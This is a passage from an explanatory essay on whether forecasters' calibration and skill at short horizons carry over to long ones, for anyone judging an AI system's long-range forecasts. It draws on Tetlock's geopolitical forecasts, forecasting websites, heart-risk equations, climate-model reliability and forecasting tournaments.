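| Topic and horizon | Base rate | Always stating the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
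| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate benchmark in the third column is demanding, because nobody could have known the base rates in 1988 or 1997. The nuclear experts beat it easily at 10 and 25 years. Averaged over all horizons, they scored 0.034 and the non-experts scored 0.057. On borders, expertise made no significant difference (0.097 for experts and 0.092 for non-experts), though both groups beat the base rate.

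Error grew with the horizon on both topics, by about 0.002 a year on nuclear questions and 0.005 a year on borders. Some of this growth has nothing to do with the forecasters. As the base rate of border changes rises from 10% to 23%, the outcomes become more uncertain and everybody's score gets worse. A fairer measure is how much of the base-rate score the forecasters managed to remove. On borders they removed about a third of it at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth at 25 years. The nuclear experts still removed half of it at 25 years. (The published scores have only two decimals, so these fractions are rough.)

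The average forecasts show a similar pattern. At 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to those that didn't. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the experts gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't.

### How well calibrated they were

Tetlock and colleagues also split the scores into parts, pooling the three horizons:

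| Group | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
| Nuclear non-experts | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.076 |
| Border experts | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.128 |
| Border non-experts | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.128 |

Every group looks well calibrated. A miscalibration of 0.002 corresponds to a typical gap of about 4.5 percentage points between forecast and frequency. Almost all of the nuclear experts' advantage came from discrimination, which was twice that of the non-experts.

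The pooled figures can't establish that human calibration lasts for 25 years, because errors at different horizons can cancel. Suppose a forecaster says 20% equally often at 5 and 25 years, and the events happen 25% of the time at the short horizon and 15% at the long one. The pooled frequency is 20%, which matches the forecasts even though the forecaster is miscalibrated at both horizons.

The study reports calibration at each horizon only by comparing the average forecast with the base rate. On nuclear questions, the average forecast was two points too high at 5 years, correct at 10, and six points too high at 25. On border questions, it was three points too low at 5 years, one point too low at 10, and three points too low at 25. By this measure, the forecasters' calibration was worse at 25 years than at 5 on nuclear questions and about the same on border questions.

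The nuclear non-experts' 25-year forecasts were six percentage points too high on average. Miscalibration is an average of squared gaps, which can't be smaller than the square of the average gap, so theirs was at least 0.06², or 0.0036. This is more than the pooled figure of 0.003.

Even this drift could be bad luck. A base rate of 12% would have a standard error of about five points if the 42 nuclear questions were independent, but they were not, since most of the countries appear twice. Measured against that base rate, the forecasters overestimated the risk by half. If Iran had tested a weapon by 2013, two more questions would have resolved as yes and the base rate would have been 17%, almost exactly the average forecast.

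The coarse scale also limits what the calibration score can show. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, and were told to answer zero if they thought the probability was closer to 0% than to 10%. As a result, 65% of judgements were zero. For rare events, zero is nearly right most of the time, and these easy forecasts dominate the average. If the zeros were perfectly calibrated, the other 35% of forecasts could have been off by a typical eight percentage points and the overall miscalibration would still have been 0.002. A zero could also mean either a 1% risk or a 4% risk, and that difference would matter to the minister.

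Bold forecasts, however, were too rare to affect the average much. The nuclear non-experts gave a probability above 50%, which on this scale means at least 60%, in 83 of about 1,800 forecasts. Only 55% of those events happened, compared with 77% for the nuclear experts' forecasts above 50%.

The roughly 6,500 judgements come from many people answering the same questions three times. At 25 years there were only 82 outcomes, 14 of them yes, and some of those were the same event counted twice. More forecasters would have improved the estimate of what people believed in 1997, but would have added no information about how often such beliefs come true.

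The researchers acknowledge small samples, a flawed scale and a rushed schedule in which people judged about one country a minute. They also concede that the questions were relatively easy and the period fairly calm. They wanted to find out whether anyone could show any skill at forecasting 25 years ahead on any topic, and the nuclear results are good evidence on that question. The results are much weaker evidence about calibration, because a few outcomes may be enough to show that one group ranks countries better than another, but it takes many outcomes to measure how often 10% forecasts come true.

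### From 5-year risks to 25-year risks

The study also tested whether people's forecasts for longer periods follow the compounding formula. If the risk is constant, someone who gives a country a 20% risk over 5 years should give it 36% over 10 and 67% over 25. Actual forecasts rose by an average of four percentage points between 5 and 10 years and another eight between 10 and 25. The formula's results differed from the actual forecasts by eight points on average, compared with ten points for adding up the five-year risks.

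Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more then raised it by less than the formula implies. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the others stayed too close to their first number. For 1997 to 2022, they reject the alternative explanation that people rightly expected the risks to change over time.

The border outcomes make the formula look less reliable than that. Four of the 40 border questions (10%) resolved as yes within 5 years. Compounding that rate with the formula gives 41% over 25 years, but the actual figure was 23%. The formula may still have been right for each border separately if a few high-risk borders changed early, like the weak aquifers in the earlier example. But a forecaster who could not tell the borders apart and was perfectly calibrated at 5 years would have been 18 points too high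 at 25 years if they had used the formula.

The same calculation works well for nuclear weapons. One of the 42 questions resolved as yes within 5 years, which compounds to 11% over 25 years, and the actual 25-year figure was 12%. An evaluator looking at both five-year records in 2002 could not have told from them alone which one could be compounded accurately.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the growth in error and extended them to 50 and 100 years. In this projection, the nuclear experts would still do better after 100 years than someone who answers 50% to every question, while the border forecasters would fall to that level just after 50 years. The curves were fitted to only three horizons. Answering 50% is also a very low standard for rare events, because it scores 0.25, while always giving a correct base rate of 12% scores about 0.10 (lower is better).

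In 1997 the participants also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within various periods of up to 100 years. The nuclear experts put the risk at 5% over 10 years and the non-experts at 13%, so the experts scored better when no such attack occurred. But both groups put the risk at about 30% over 50 years and about 40% over 100 years, so the experts' better score so far doesn't help anyone choose between their forecasts for 2097.

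### Calibration on forecasting websites

Public forecasting websites have far more forecasts, though at shorter horizons. PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, let anyone write a question, forecast it and later judge the outcome. One dataset from the site contains 47,548 forecasts by 1,846 users, including 1,369 forecasts made more than five years ahead. Metaculus, which opened in 2015, has stricter rules for resolving questions, and its published data give the crowd's forecast instead of each user's.

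On both sites, events happened less often than people expected, and the gap was wider at long horizons. The Metaculus crowd was very well calibrated on forecasts of less than a year, but its longer forecasts tended to be too high. Taken at face value, the crowd's good calibration at a checkable horizon did not fully transfer to a longer one.

The lines below roughly quantify the gap for PredictionBook by converting a stated probability p into an estimate of how often the event happens. They are based on individual forecasts by users who had made at least 25, using half of the data.

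| Horizon | Fitted line | Value of a 90% forecast | Value of a 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.9400p − 0.0154 | 83% | 8% |
| 1 to 3 years | 0.9122p − 0.1066 | 71% | −2% |
| 3 to 5 years | 0.8927p − 0.0837 | 72% | 1% |
| Over 5 years | 0.8587p − 0.1089 | 66% | −2% |

A 90% forecast thus corresponded to a probability of about 83% if the question resolved within a year, and about 66% if it took more than five. The negative values in the last column are impossible, so a straight line can't be the right correction for low forecasts such as the minister's 10%. On the other half of the data, the lines gave good calibration only for horizons under a year. The calibration plot for horizons over five years also contains only 91 forecasts above 80%. The 66% is best read as a rough sign that events given a high probability long in advance happened much less often than forecast.

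More experienced users were less overconfident. Users who had made only one forecast would have improved their scores by moving it almost halfway to 50%, while those who had made more than 100 needed to move theirs only 6% of the way. But at horizons over a year, even the most experienced group expected too many things to happen. One plausible reason is that most questions ask whether a specific thing will happen, and people are reluctant to give a low probability to a believable story that has years to come true.

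Part of the gap may be an artefact of how the horizons are measured. In these data, the horizon is the time until a question actually resolved, and a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only as yes. Suppose there are 100 such questions with a six-year deadline, each with a 50% chance of yes and a constant yearly risk. About 44 of the events happen in the first five years, so those forecasts are grouped with the shorter horizons. Of the remaining 56, six happen in the sixth year and 50 never do. Among forecasts with horizons over five years, events given a 50% chance therefore happen only 11% of the time, even though every forecast gave the correct probability.

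Questions about a fixed date, such as the price of oil on a certain day, don't have this problem. The data mix both kinds, so it is hard to say how much of the drop from 83% to 66% is real. Anyone scoring AI forecasts can avoid the problem if they group the forecasts by the deadline in the question and score them only after it has passed.

Prediction markets have a different bias. A contract typically pays a dollar if the event happens, and its price serves as the probability. Page and Clemen (2013) showed that prices of long-dated contracts drift towards 50% when traders earn no interest on the money they commit. Suppose a contract that resolves in five years costs 85 cents, and a trader believes the event is 90% likely. She can expect 90 cents from the contract, but 85 cents in a savings account at 5% would grow to $1.08, so she doesn't buy. Another trader, who believes the event is 80%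 likely, can bet against it for 15 cents. He can expect 20 cents, compared with 19 from the savings account, so he bets. Both traders think the price is wrong by five points, but only the one whose trade pushes it towards 50% has a reason to trade.

Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large prediction markets, fit this pattern. They are almost perfectly calibrated within an hour of resolution, but an event priced at 70 cents a month ahead has about a 75% chance of happening. Both companies now pay interest on some positions, though whether this has improved the prices is unknown.

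Confident long-range forecasts on PredictionBook were too high, while confident long-range prices on these markets are too low. A correction that helps one group would make the other less accurate. An evaluator therefore can't apply a long-horizon correction from human data to an AI system without knowing which way that system errs.

### Why long-range questions can look easier

Despite their worse calibration, the long-range forecasts on PredictionBook had better Brier scores, averaging 0.140 for horizons over five years and 0.162 for those under a year. This is probably because the questions were different, since people are unlikely to predict better five years ahead than five months ahead.

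A forecaster can get a better (lower) Brier score on long-range questions than on short-range ones despite knowing less about them. Suppose the short-range questions have a base rate of 40%, so their uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the long-range questions have a base rate of 10%, so theirs is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated on both, has a discrimination of 0.08 on the short-range questions, and knows only the base rate of the long-range ones. Their Brier score is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16 at short range and 0.09 at long range.

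The long-range questions on PredictionBook seem to have included a larger share to which the answer was very probably no. Forecasts below 10% made up about 27% of all forecasts at horizons under a year and 44% at horizons over five years.

A common check on calibration also fails here because it can miss forecasts that are all too high. The check compares actual scores with those that perfectly calibrated forecasts would have earned. If PredictionBook users had been perfectly calibrated, forecasts like theirs would have scored 0.138 under a year and 0.118 over five years. Their actual scores were worse by 0.024 and 0.022, so calibration appears to have held steady. However, events given 30% that happen 20% of the time produce a score of 0.17, which is 0.04 better than a calibrated 30% would earn. Events given 70% that happen 60% of the time produce 0.25, which is 0.04 worse than a calibrated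 70% would earn, so a forecaster who is ten points too high on both would pass the check perfectly.

In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav separated the effect of the questions from the effect of time. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and error was tiny, at 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. On PredictionBook, questions that took longer to resolve received slightly more accurate forecasts. But among forecasts on the same question, later ones were generally more accurate on both sites. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group weakens or reverses when the groups are combined.

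niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance. For PredictionBook, one type of curve put it at 18 years and another at 75 days or less. Half of the forecasts looked less than four months ahead, so the data say very little about decades.

Another way to account for differences between questions is to measure skill relative to the base rate, as in the earlier comparison of nuclear and border forecasts. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* does this for a site that hosts thousands of user-made markets. Young markets have about the same raw Brier scores whether they run for a short or a long time, but their skill relative to the base rate falls as the lifespan grows, so a benchmark that reported only raw scores would not show the decline. A few days after it opens, a market that will resolve in a year contains essentially no information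 beyond the base rate.

The cleanest solution is to ask the same questions at every horizon. Tetlock and colleagues did this, so the choice of questions can't explain why their border forecasters lost most of their advantage over the base rate between 10 and 25 years. An evaluator could ask an AI system for forecasts about the same aquifers 1, 5 and 20 years ahead and score each forecast when its deadline passes.

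## Long-range predictions in medicine and climate science

Tetlock and colleagues had only 82 outcomes to score after 25 years. Medical researchers can collect thousands of outcomes in ten years, because they make the same prediction about many people and then follow them. Climate scientists have no outcomes yet for the end of this century, but they have argued for years about whether they can use a model's short-range record to correct its long-range projections. Much of that argument applies to the minister's 10%.

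### A ten-year risk equation

The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate a person's chance of having a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published them in 2013, and doctors use them to help decide who should take cholesterol-lowering statins. The inputs are age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure, use of blood pressure medicine, diabetes and smoking. According to *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*, the equations come from studies of more than 24,000 Americans aged 40 to 79 who had no cardiovascular disease at the start.

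To check the equations, an evaluator needs a different group of people who were measured at least ten years ago. Suppose a study measured 5,000 people in 2000, and the equations predict an average ten-year risk of 10% from those measurements. About 500 people should then have had a heart attack or stroke by 2010. If only 350 did, the equations overestimated the risk by 43%. The evaluator repeats the comparison separately for men and women, and for people at low and high predicted risk, in case opposite errors cancelled out in the total.

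The 2013 equations for predicting ten-year cardiovascular risk can be tested without a ten-year wait. They are fixed formulas that use only the original measurements, so they can be applied to people who were measured at least ten years ago. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine* dates their first validation to 2014. That validation used five-year outcomes in a population similar to the original one. The predictions were about right for people with a ten-year risk below 7.5% and too high for people above it.

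The errors were larger in Germany. *Recalibration of the ACC/AHA Risk Score in Two Population-Based German Cohorts* compared predicted and observed risk in two studies called KORA and HNR:

| Cohort | Predicted | Observed | Overestimate | Predicted after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KORA | 10.0% | 7.3% | 37% | 6.7% |
| HNR | 10.7% | 6.4% | 66% | 7.2% |

The same researchers tested a European risk score, which predicts a rarer outcome. Its predictions were 5% too high in KORA but 85% too high in HNR. An evaluator who had tested it only in KORA would have called it well calibrated for Germans.

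The largest errors were in a Southern California health system. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* found that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated ten-year risk there by 68% for White women to 125% for Black men. In a set of research cohorts, the equations overestimated risk by 22% to 48%.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the overestimates. One is that treatment has improved since the original studies, so statins and heart procedures now prevent some of the predicted events. Another is that the new populations are healthier or otherwise different. A third is that the newer studies miss some heart attacks. The Californian data allow a partial test of the third explanation. When the researchers also counted heart attacks that hospitals had recorded as a secondary diagnosis, the largest overestimate fell from 125% to 106%, so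 missed events probably account for only part of it.

Better treatment doesn't seem to fully explain the overestimate either. If everyone in HNR took a new drug that cut their risk by a quarter, the predicted 10.7% would fall to 8.0%, still well above the observed 6.4%. *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* cites studies in which statins, heart procedures and more thorough detection of events together could not fully explain the overestimates.

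These errors affect decisions. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* compared the equations with a version refitted to patients in the US veterans' health system. Among 1.1 million white men, 19% were above a threshold for considering statins under the original equations but below it under the refitted version.

Recalibration removed most of the average error in Germany, but it can't improve discrimination, because rescaling everyone's risk leaves people in the same order. In both American datasets, the equations gave the higher risk to the person who had an event sooner in roughly 65% to 74% of pairs, before and after recalibration.

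The errors seem to have had more to do with who the patients were and when they lived than with the length of the forecast. Predictions for the veterans were too high even at five years, as were some in the first validation. Five years of outcomes from a doctor's own patients would probably be a better guide to their ten-year risk than ten years of outcomes from the original studies.

### An AI model of disease

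In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi-2M, an AI model they built by modifying GPT-2, an early language model. It processes a medical history much as a language model processes text. Its input is a list of diagnoses with the person's age at each one, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about 500,000 British adults between 2006 and 2010, and kept the other 100,639 for validation.

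The model gives a daily rate, λ, for death and for each of more than 1,000 diseases. The chance of getting a disease within a year is then

1 − e^(−365.25λ)

which is the compounding formula applied continuously instead of year by year. The researchers consider its assumption of a constant rate reasonable for short periods. For longer ones they run simulations. The model draws a next diagnosis and a date for it, adds them to the person's record, recalculates every rate and repeats. The risks can therefore rise as the simulated person ages, so the model need not repeat the saltwater forecaster's mistake. It can estimate how risks change after 60 because its training data include people who have already lived through their sixties and seventies.

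To measure calibration, Shmatko and colleagues selected people who developed a disease and others of the same age and sex. For each person, they used the rate the model had predicted from the latest record, provided that record was less than a year old. They then grouped the predictions by size and compared the predicted rate in each group with the frequency of the disease. The two matched closely, but this establishes calibration only for forecasts made less than a year ahead.

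The Danish test also had a short horizon, although it used decades of data. The researchers applied the model without retraining to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80, whose hospital records went back as far as 1978. They gave it all the data up to the start of 2016, skipped a year, and scored its predictions against diagnoses made during 2017. Delphi-2M averaged 67% in Denmark and 69% in a similar test in Britain on the pairwise measure of discrimination used earlier for language models, where guessing scores 50%. The small drop is encouraging, especially as the Danish records contained nothing about smoking, drinking or weight.

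Shmatko and colleagues also measured how discrimination changes with the horizon. In the validation group, it averaged 76% when the model had all records up to the diagnosis, and 70% when they withheld the last ten years. The comparisons were between people of similar age and the same sex, so the model was not just predicting that older people get ill. These figures don't measure calibration.

The best evidence on long-range calibration comes from the simulations, in which the researchers gave the model the records of about 63,600 people up to age 60 and simulated one future for each. Ten to fifteen years into the simulations, disease rates across the whole group were close to the real ones, and the model also captured the differences between heavier and lighter smokers. It was much less informative about individuals. About 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct in the first year, and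 less than 14% were correct after 20 years. Predictions based only on age and sex would have been right 12% or 13% of the time. The long-range forecasts were roughly right on average but had lost most of their advantage over the base rate, much like the 25-year forecasts about borders.

Even the match in average rates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people in the simulation lived through the same years as the people in the training data. If a new drug had halved heart attacks in 2010, the model could have learned this from the training group and applied it to the validation group. An aquifer forecaster would have the same advantage if it were tested on half of a country's wells after seeing what happened to the other half. This design can't detect the kind of drift that may have made the heart equations inaccurate. Testing on later years that were held back from training can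 detect it, but the tests that did this covered only one year.

The model also learned some patterns that reflect how the data were recorded. It predicts blood poisoning at eight times the usual rate for people who have any other hospital record, partly because some participants' hospital records were missing from UK Biobank. Such a pattern can improve a model's scores on the database it came from but fail to hold in others.

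### Rerunning old forecasts

Weather centres test a forecasting model by rerunning it from dates in the past. They give it the state of the atmosphere and ocean on, say, 1 November 1985, have it predict the following winter, and compare the result with what happened. They repeat each run from slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs in which an event happens as its probability. If nine of 15 runs produce a dry winter, the forecast probability of a dry winter is 60%.

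The European weather centre ECMWF reran its fourth seasonal forecasting system from the first day of every month from 1981 to 2010. This gave 360 starting dates, but only 30 winters for any one region. *Verification of regional model trends*, by van Oldenborgh, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues, reports that forecasters routinely rerun a new model on past dates before introducing it, to check its calibration (which they call "reliability"), and that forecasting systems tend to be overconfident.

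Rerunning works for the same reason as testing the heart equations on old data: the model calculates the winter from its starting conditions and cannot look up the answer. (A language model may have read about the winter of 1985, which makes such tests harder.)

Reruns can show directly whether calibration transfers from one horizon to another. Palmer and Weisheimer (2018), in *A Simple Pedagogical Model Linking Initial-Value Reliability with Trustworthiness*, examined ECMWF forecasts of weekly rainfall in Europe from 80 starting dates. The forecasts for days 4 to 11 were well calibrated, but for days 12 to 18 and later, the forecast event occurred about equally often whatever probability the model had given.

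Nobody can check rainfall projections for the 2080s in this way, because instruments have never recorded the full effects of such a large rise in greenhouse gases.

### Correcting climate projections

Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008), in *Toward seamless prediction*, proposed using seasonal forecasts to correct projections that can't yet be checked, because some of the same processes, such as cloud formation, affect both next winter's rain and the rain in the 2080s. If a model represents these processes badly, its seasonal forecasts should be poorly calibrated, and its long-range projections deserve less trust. Palmer, in *Towards the Seamless Prediction of Weather and Climate*, was most worried about faults that all climate models share, which can't be found by comparing the models.

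The correction can be written as a simple formula:

adjusted probability = base rate + slope × (projected probability − base rate)

The slope is how much the observed frequency rises for each extra point of probability in the seasonal forecasts. Suppose "dry" means drier than two-thirds of twentieth-century winters, which makes the base rate 33%, and a model projects a 60% chance of a dry winter in the 2080s. If the model's seasonal forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the slope is 1 and the projection stays at 60%. If the slope is 0.5, the projection falls to about 47%, and if it is 0, the projection falls to the base rate. Palmer gave the example of dry winters in northern Europe. The models gave strong probabilities about future ones, but their seasonal forecasts were poorly calibrated, so he recommended discounting the projections.

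Scaife, Buontempo and colleagues (2009) objected in a comment published under the same title. Their objection, as Palmer and Weisheimer summarise it, is that seasonal forecasts predict only the climate's natural fluctuations, so they are largely irrelevant to projections of its long-term response to greenhouse gases.

Cai, Shin and colleagues (2009) studied the American weather service's reruns of seasonal temperature forecasts for 1982 to 2006, which used a model that kept greenhouse gases at their 1988 level. The forecasts followed year-to-year changes very closely, but their discrepancy with the observed temperatures changed over time. Each forecast started from current observations, which already included most of the warming so far, so the incorrect gas level had only a few months to cause an error. The saltwater forecaster's one-year forecasts stayed calibrated for the same reason. A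 50-year projection from the weather service's model would have left out the main cause of the change in temperature.

Palmer and Weisheimer replied with a toy example in which a ball rolls down a channel into a left or a right cup. The real channel has a twist that the simplified model leaves out. In both versions the ball lands in each cup half of the time, so their averages match. A fan, which represents greenhouse gases, makes the right cup less likely in the model but the left cup less likely in reality. Forecasting from points partway down the channel can reveal the error before anyone turns on the fan. From some of these points, the model gives the left cup a 100% chance, but the ball always lands in the right one.

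The example shows that poor short-range forecasts can reveal a wrong long-range response, but not that they usually do. Palmer and Weisheimer claim only that good calibration at short range is "necessary (but certainly not sufficient)" for confidence in the long-range response.

### Testing the correction

Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016), in *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability*, tested the correction by using a detailed climate model in place of the real world. They scored seasonal forecasts for 1979 to 2003 from a coarser version of the model against the detailed one, then used the results to adjust the coarser version's projections for 2075 to 2099. The adjusted projections were closer to the detailed model's in all 21 regions studied. The largest improvement, a 34% reduction in error, was for dry summers around the Mediterranean.

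This result is weaker than it sounds. For each region, the researchers chose the correction strength, from none to full, that brought the projections closest to the "truth". The correction therefore could not make the projections worse, and nobody could choose its strength this way for the real 2080s. The improvement also didn't seem to depend on how poor the seasonal calibration had been, although the proposal suggests that the worst-calibrated regions should gain most. Both versions used the same sea temperatures, so the test covered fast atmospheric processes but not the ocean's slow response.

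A later study avoided the first of these problems. *Reply to RC3* (2020), a document from its public review, describes applying correction methods from seasonal forecasting to half-century projections for Europe. The researchers used other climate models in place of observations and tested the corrections on data they had not used to fit them. The corrections generally improved calibration and rarely made it significantly worse. However, this kind of test can't reveal a fault that all the models share.

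Christensen and Berner (2019), in *From reliable weather forecasts to skilful climate response*, pointed out that nobody had given a rigorous reason to link the reliability of weather forecasts to the skill of climate predictions, and tried to work one out. In their analysis, short-range forecasts depend mostly on patterns that grow quickly, such as storms, while the climate's average response to a lasting influence, such as more greenhouse gases, depends on the patterns that change most slowly. Seasonal forecasts depend on both, so they are more informative about climate than weather forecasts are, but they can also fail because of fast patterns that hardly matter in the long run.

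They tested this in a simplified mathematical atmosphere, where they could apply a push and see the true response. Christensen and Berner (2018), in *Seamless Prediction*, report results for three forecasting models:

| Forecasting model | Short-range forecasts well calibrated? | Good response to the push? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model fitted to past data | Yes | No |
| Physical equations with crude random noise | No | Yes |
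| Physical equations with realistic random noise | Yes | Yes |

In this toy system, good short-range calibration was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good long-range response. The statistical model forecast well while conditions stayed the same and failed when they changed. The second model did not represent the fastest processes realistically, but its equations described the slow ones correctly. It is hard to say which model an AI system giving policy advice would resemble. A language model learns from past data, as the statistical model did, but its data include textbooks that explain how groundwater flows.

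### How an aquifer policy compares

Medicine has many similar cases. The Californian data alone included 7,165 heart attacks and strokes, whereas the minister has one pumping policy and perhaps a few dozen comparable aquifers. The nearest equivalent to Delphi-2M's older patients would be aquifers elsewhere that farms have already pumped heavily for 20 years. Their outcomes would provide a base rate at the right horizon, though the heart equations' results in Germany suggest that a base rate from one place could be badly wrong in another.

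Heart attacks also have a fairly stable definition, but the way hospitals recorded them still changed the measured error. The minister can get a similarly stable definition by replacing "serious harm" with a salt concentration in named wells.

Researchers can keep heart-risk equations and weather models unchanged while testing them on old data. They were still testing the 2013 heart-risk equations in 2024. Developers replace AI systems much faster, so a system that makes 20-year forecasts will be long out of use by the time the outcomes are known. Its successor may be better, but it will need its own evidence of calibration.

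The aquifer does have a partly known mechanism. Physical laws govern the movement of salt water, and hydrologists can rerun a groundwater model from the 1990s much as weather centres rerun theirs. But no such laws predict whether farmers will drill illegal wells or a later government will relax the limits. The policy is also a new intervention, like the fan in the toy example. If the AI system's track record covers only aquifers at their present rates of pumping, it can't show whether the system can predict how they would respond to more pumping.

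## Whether short-run accuracy shows whom to trust on the long run

A minister who can't check a 20-year forecast can still try to choose a good forecaster. Suppose ten AI systems, or ten hydrologists, give him different probabilities that salt will ruin the wells. He could score them all on questions that resolve within a year, rank them, and give the best ones more weight on the 20-year question. This would work if forecasters who do better at one year also tend to do better at 20, even if he didn't know how large their errors are at 20 years.

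The assumption that short-run accuracy shows whom to trust on the long run is weaker than the assumption that calibration transfers, but it could still be false. It requires that skill persists from one set of questions to the next, that the scores measure skill well enough to rank people, and that the ranking holds at the longer horizon. Forecasting tournaments have produced good evidence that skill persists, but very little evidence about long horizons.

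### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a competition to find accurate ways of forecasting world events. Several research groups recruited forecasters and asked them the same questions. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) reports that the superforecasters in one group, the Good Judgment Project, were the most accurate 2% of about 5,000 volunteers.

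The project's main finding was that forecasting skill is fairly stable. People who had forecast well tended to keep forecasting well, so the project could improve its combined forecasts by giving them more weight. But Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) point out in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that the project's questions covered events only weeks or months ahead.

Himmelstein and colleagues also measured how well a track record predicts later accuracy, using a 2018 follow-up competition with 188 questions that stayed open for 68 days on average. Forecasts became more accurate as the resolution date approached, so a simple average would favour people who forecast late, and they therefore also used scores that adjusted for timing. They compared each person's scores on the first 94 questions to resolve with their scores on the last 94. For the 326 people who had made at least five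 forecasts, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on the scoring method.

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.38 means that, of two forecasters picked at random, the one who did better on the first set of questions has about a 62% chance of doing better on the second. A correlation this size is useful for combining hundreds of forecasts, but it is a weak basis for choosing one adviser over another. Much of the weakness comes from noisy scores, since these forecasters had answered an average of only about 14 questions each. An AI system can answer every question, so its score should be less noisy.

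### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 172 questions, some short-range and some very long-range. From June to October, 169 people answered questions about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Roughly half were superforecasters, and most of the rest were experts on these threats. The organisers planned to compare people's accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

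The two groups disagreed widely about the rest of the century. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives these median estimates:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |

They disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave a high estimate for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others, so the disagreement was partly about how dangerous the world is in general.

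Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though the organisers paid people for persuasive arguments. The remaining hope for settling the disagreement was that one side would prove more accurate on questions that resolved early.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback is slow and early outcomes that bear on the distant ones are hard to find. The experts' median may also differ from that of experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about these risks is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts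 dropped out, while a fifth of the superforecasters did.

### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts working in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

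The overall tie hides large differences between topics. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
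| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose one expert and one superforecaster gave exactly these probabilities. The expert gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecaster did. If the four outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the expert's favour. But all four depended on the general pace of AI progress, and if they were effectively a single outcome, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1. Either way, it is evidence about who better judged that pace, and someone can expect fast progress without expecting a catastrophe.

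The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

On all of these questions, the specialists expected more progress in their field than the superforecasters did. This made the specialists more accurate than the superforecasters on the AI questions and less accurate on the two climate technology questions. If the minister ranks his advisers on questions that resolve soon, who comes first could therefore depend on which questions he chooses.

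Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued. Forecasters who expect little change score well on such questions. The saltwater forecaster described earlier would have done so for the ten years before the salt reached the wells.

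Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. A median removes errors that point in different directions but not errors that everyone shares, as the hydrogen forecasts show.

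### Accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100

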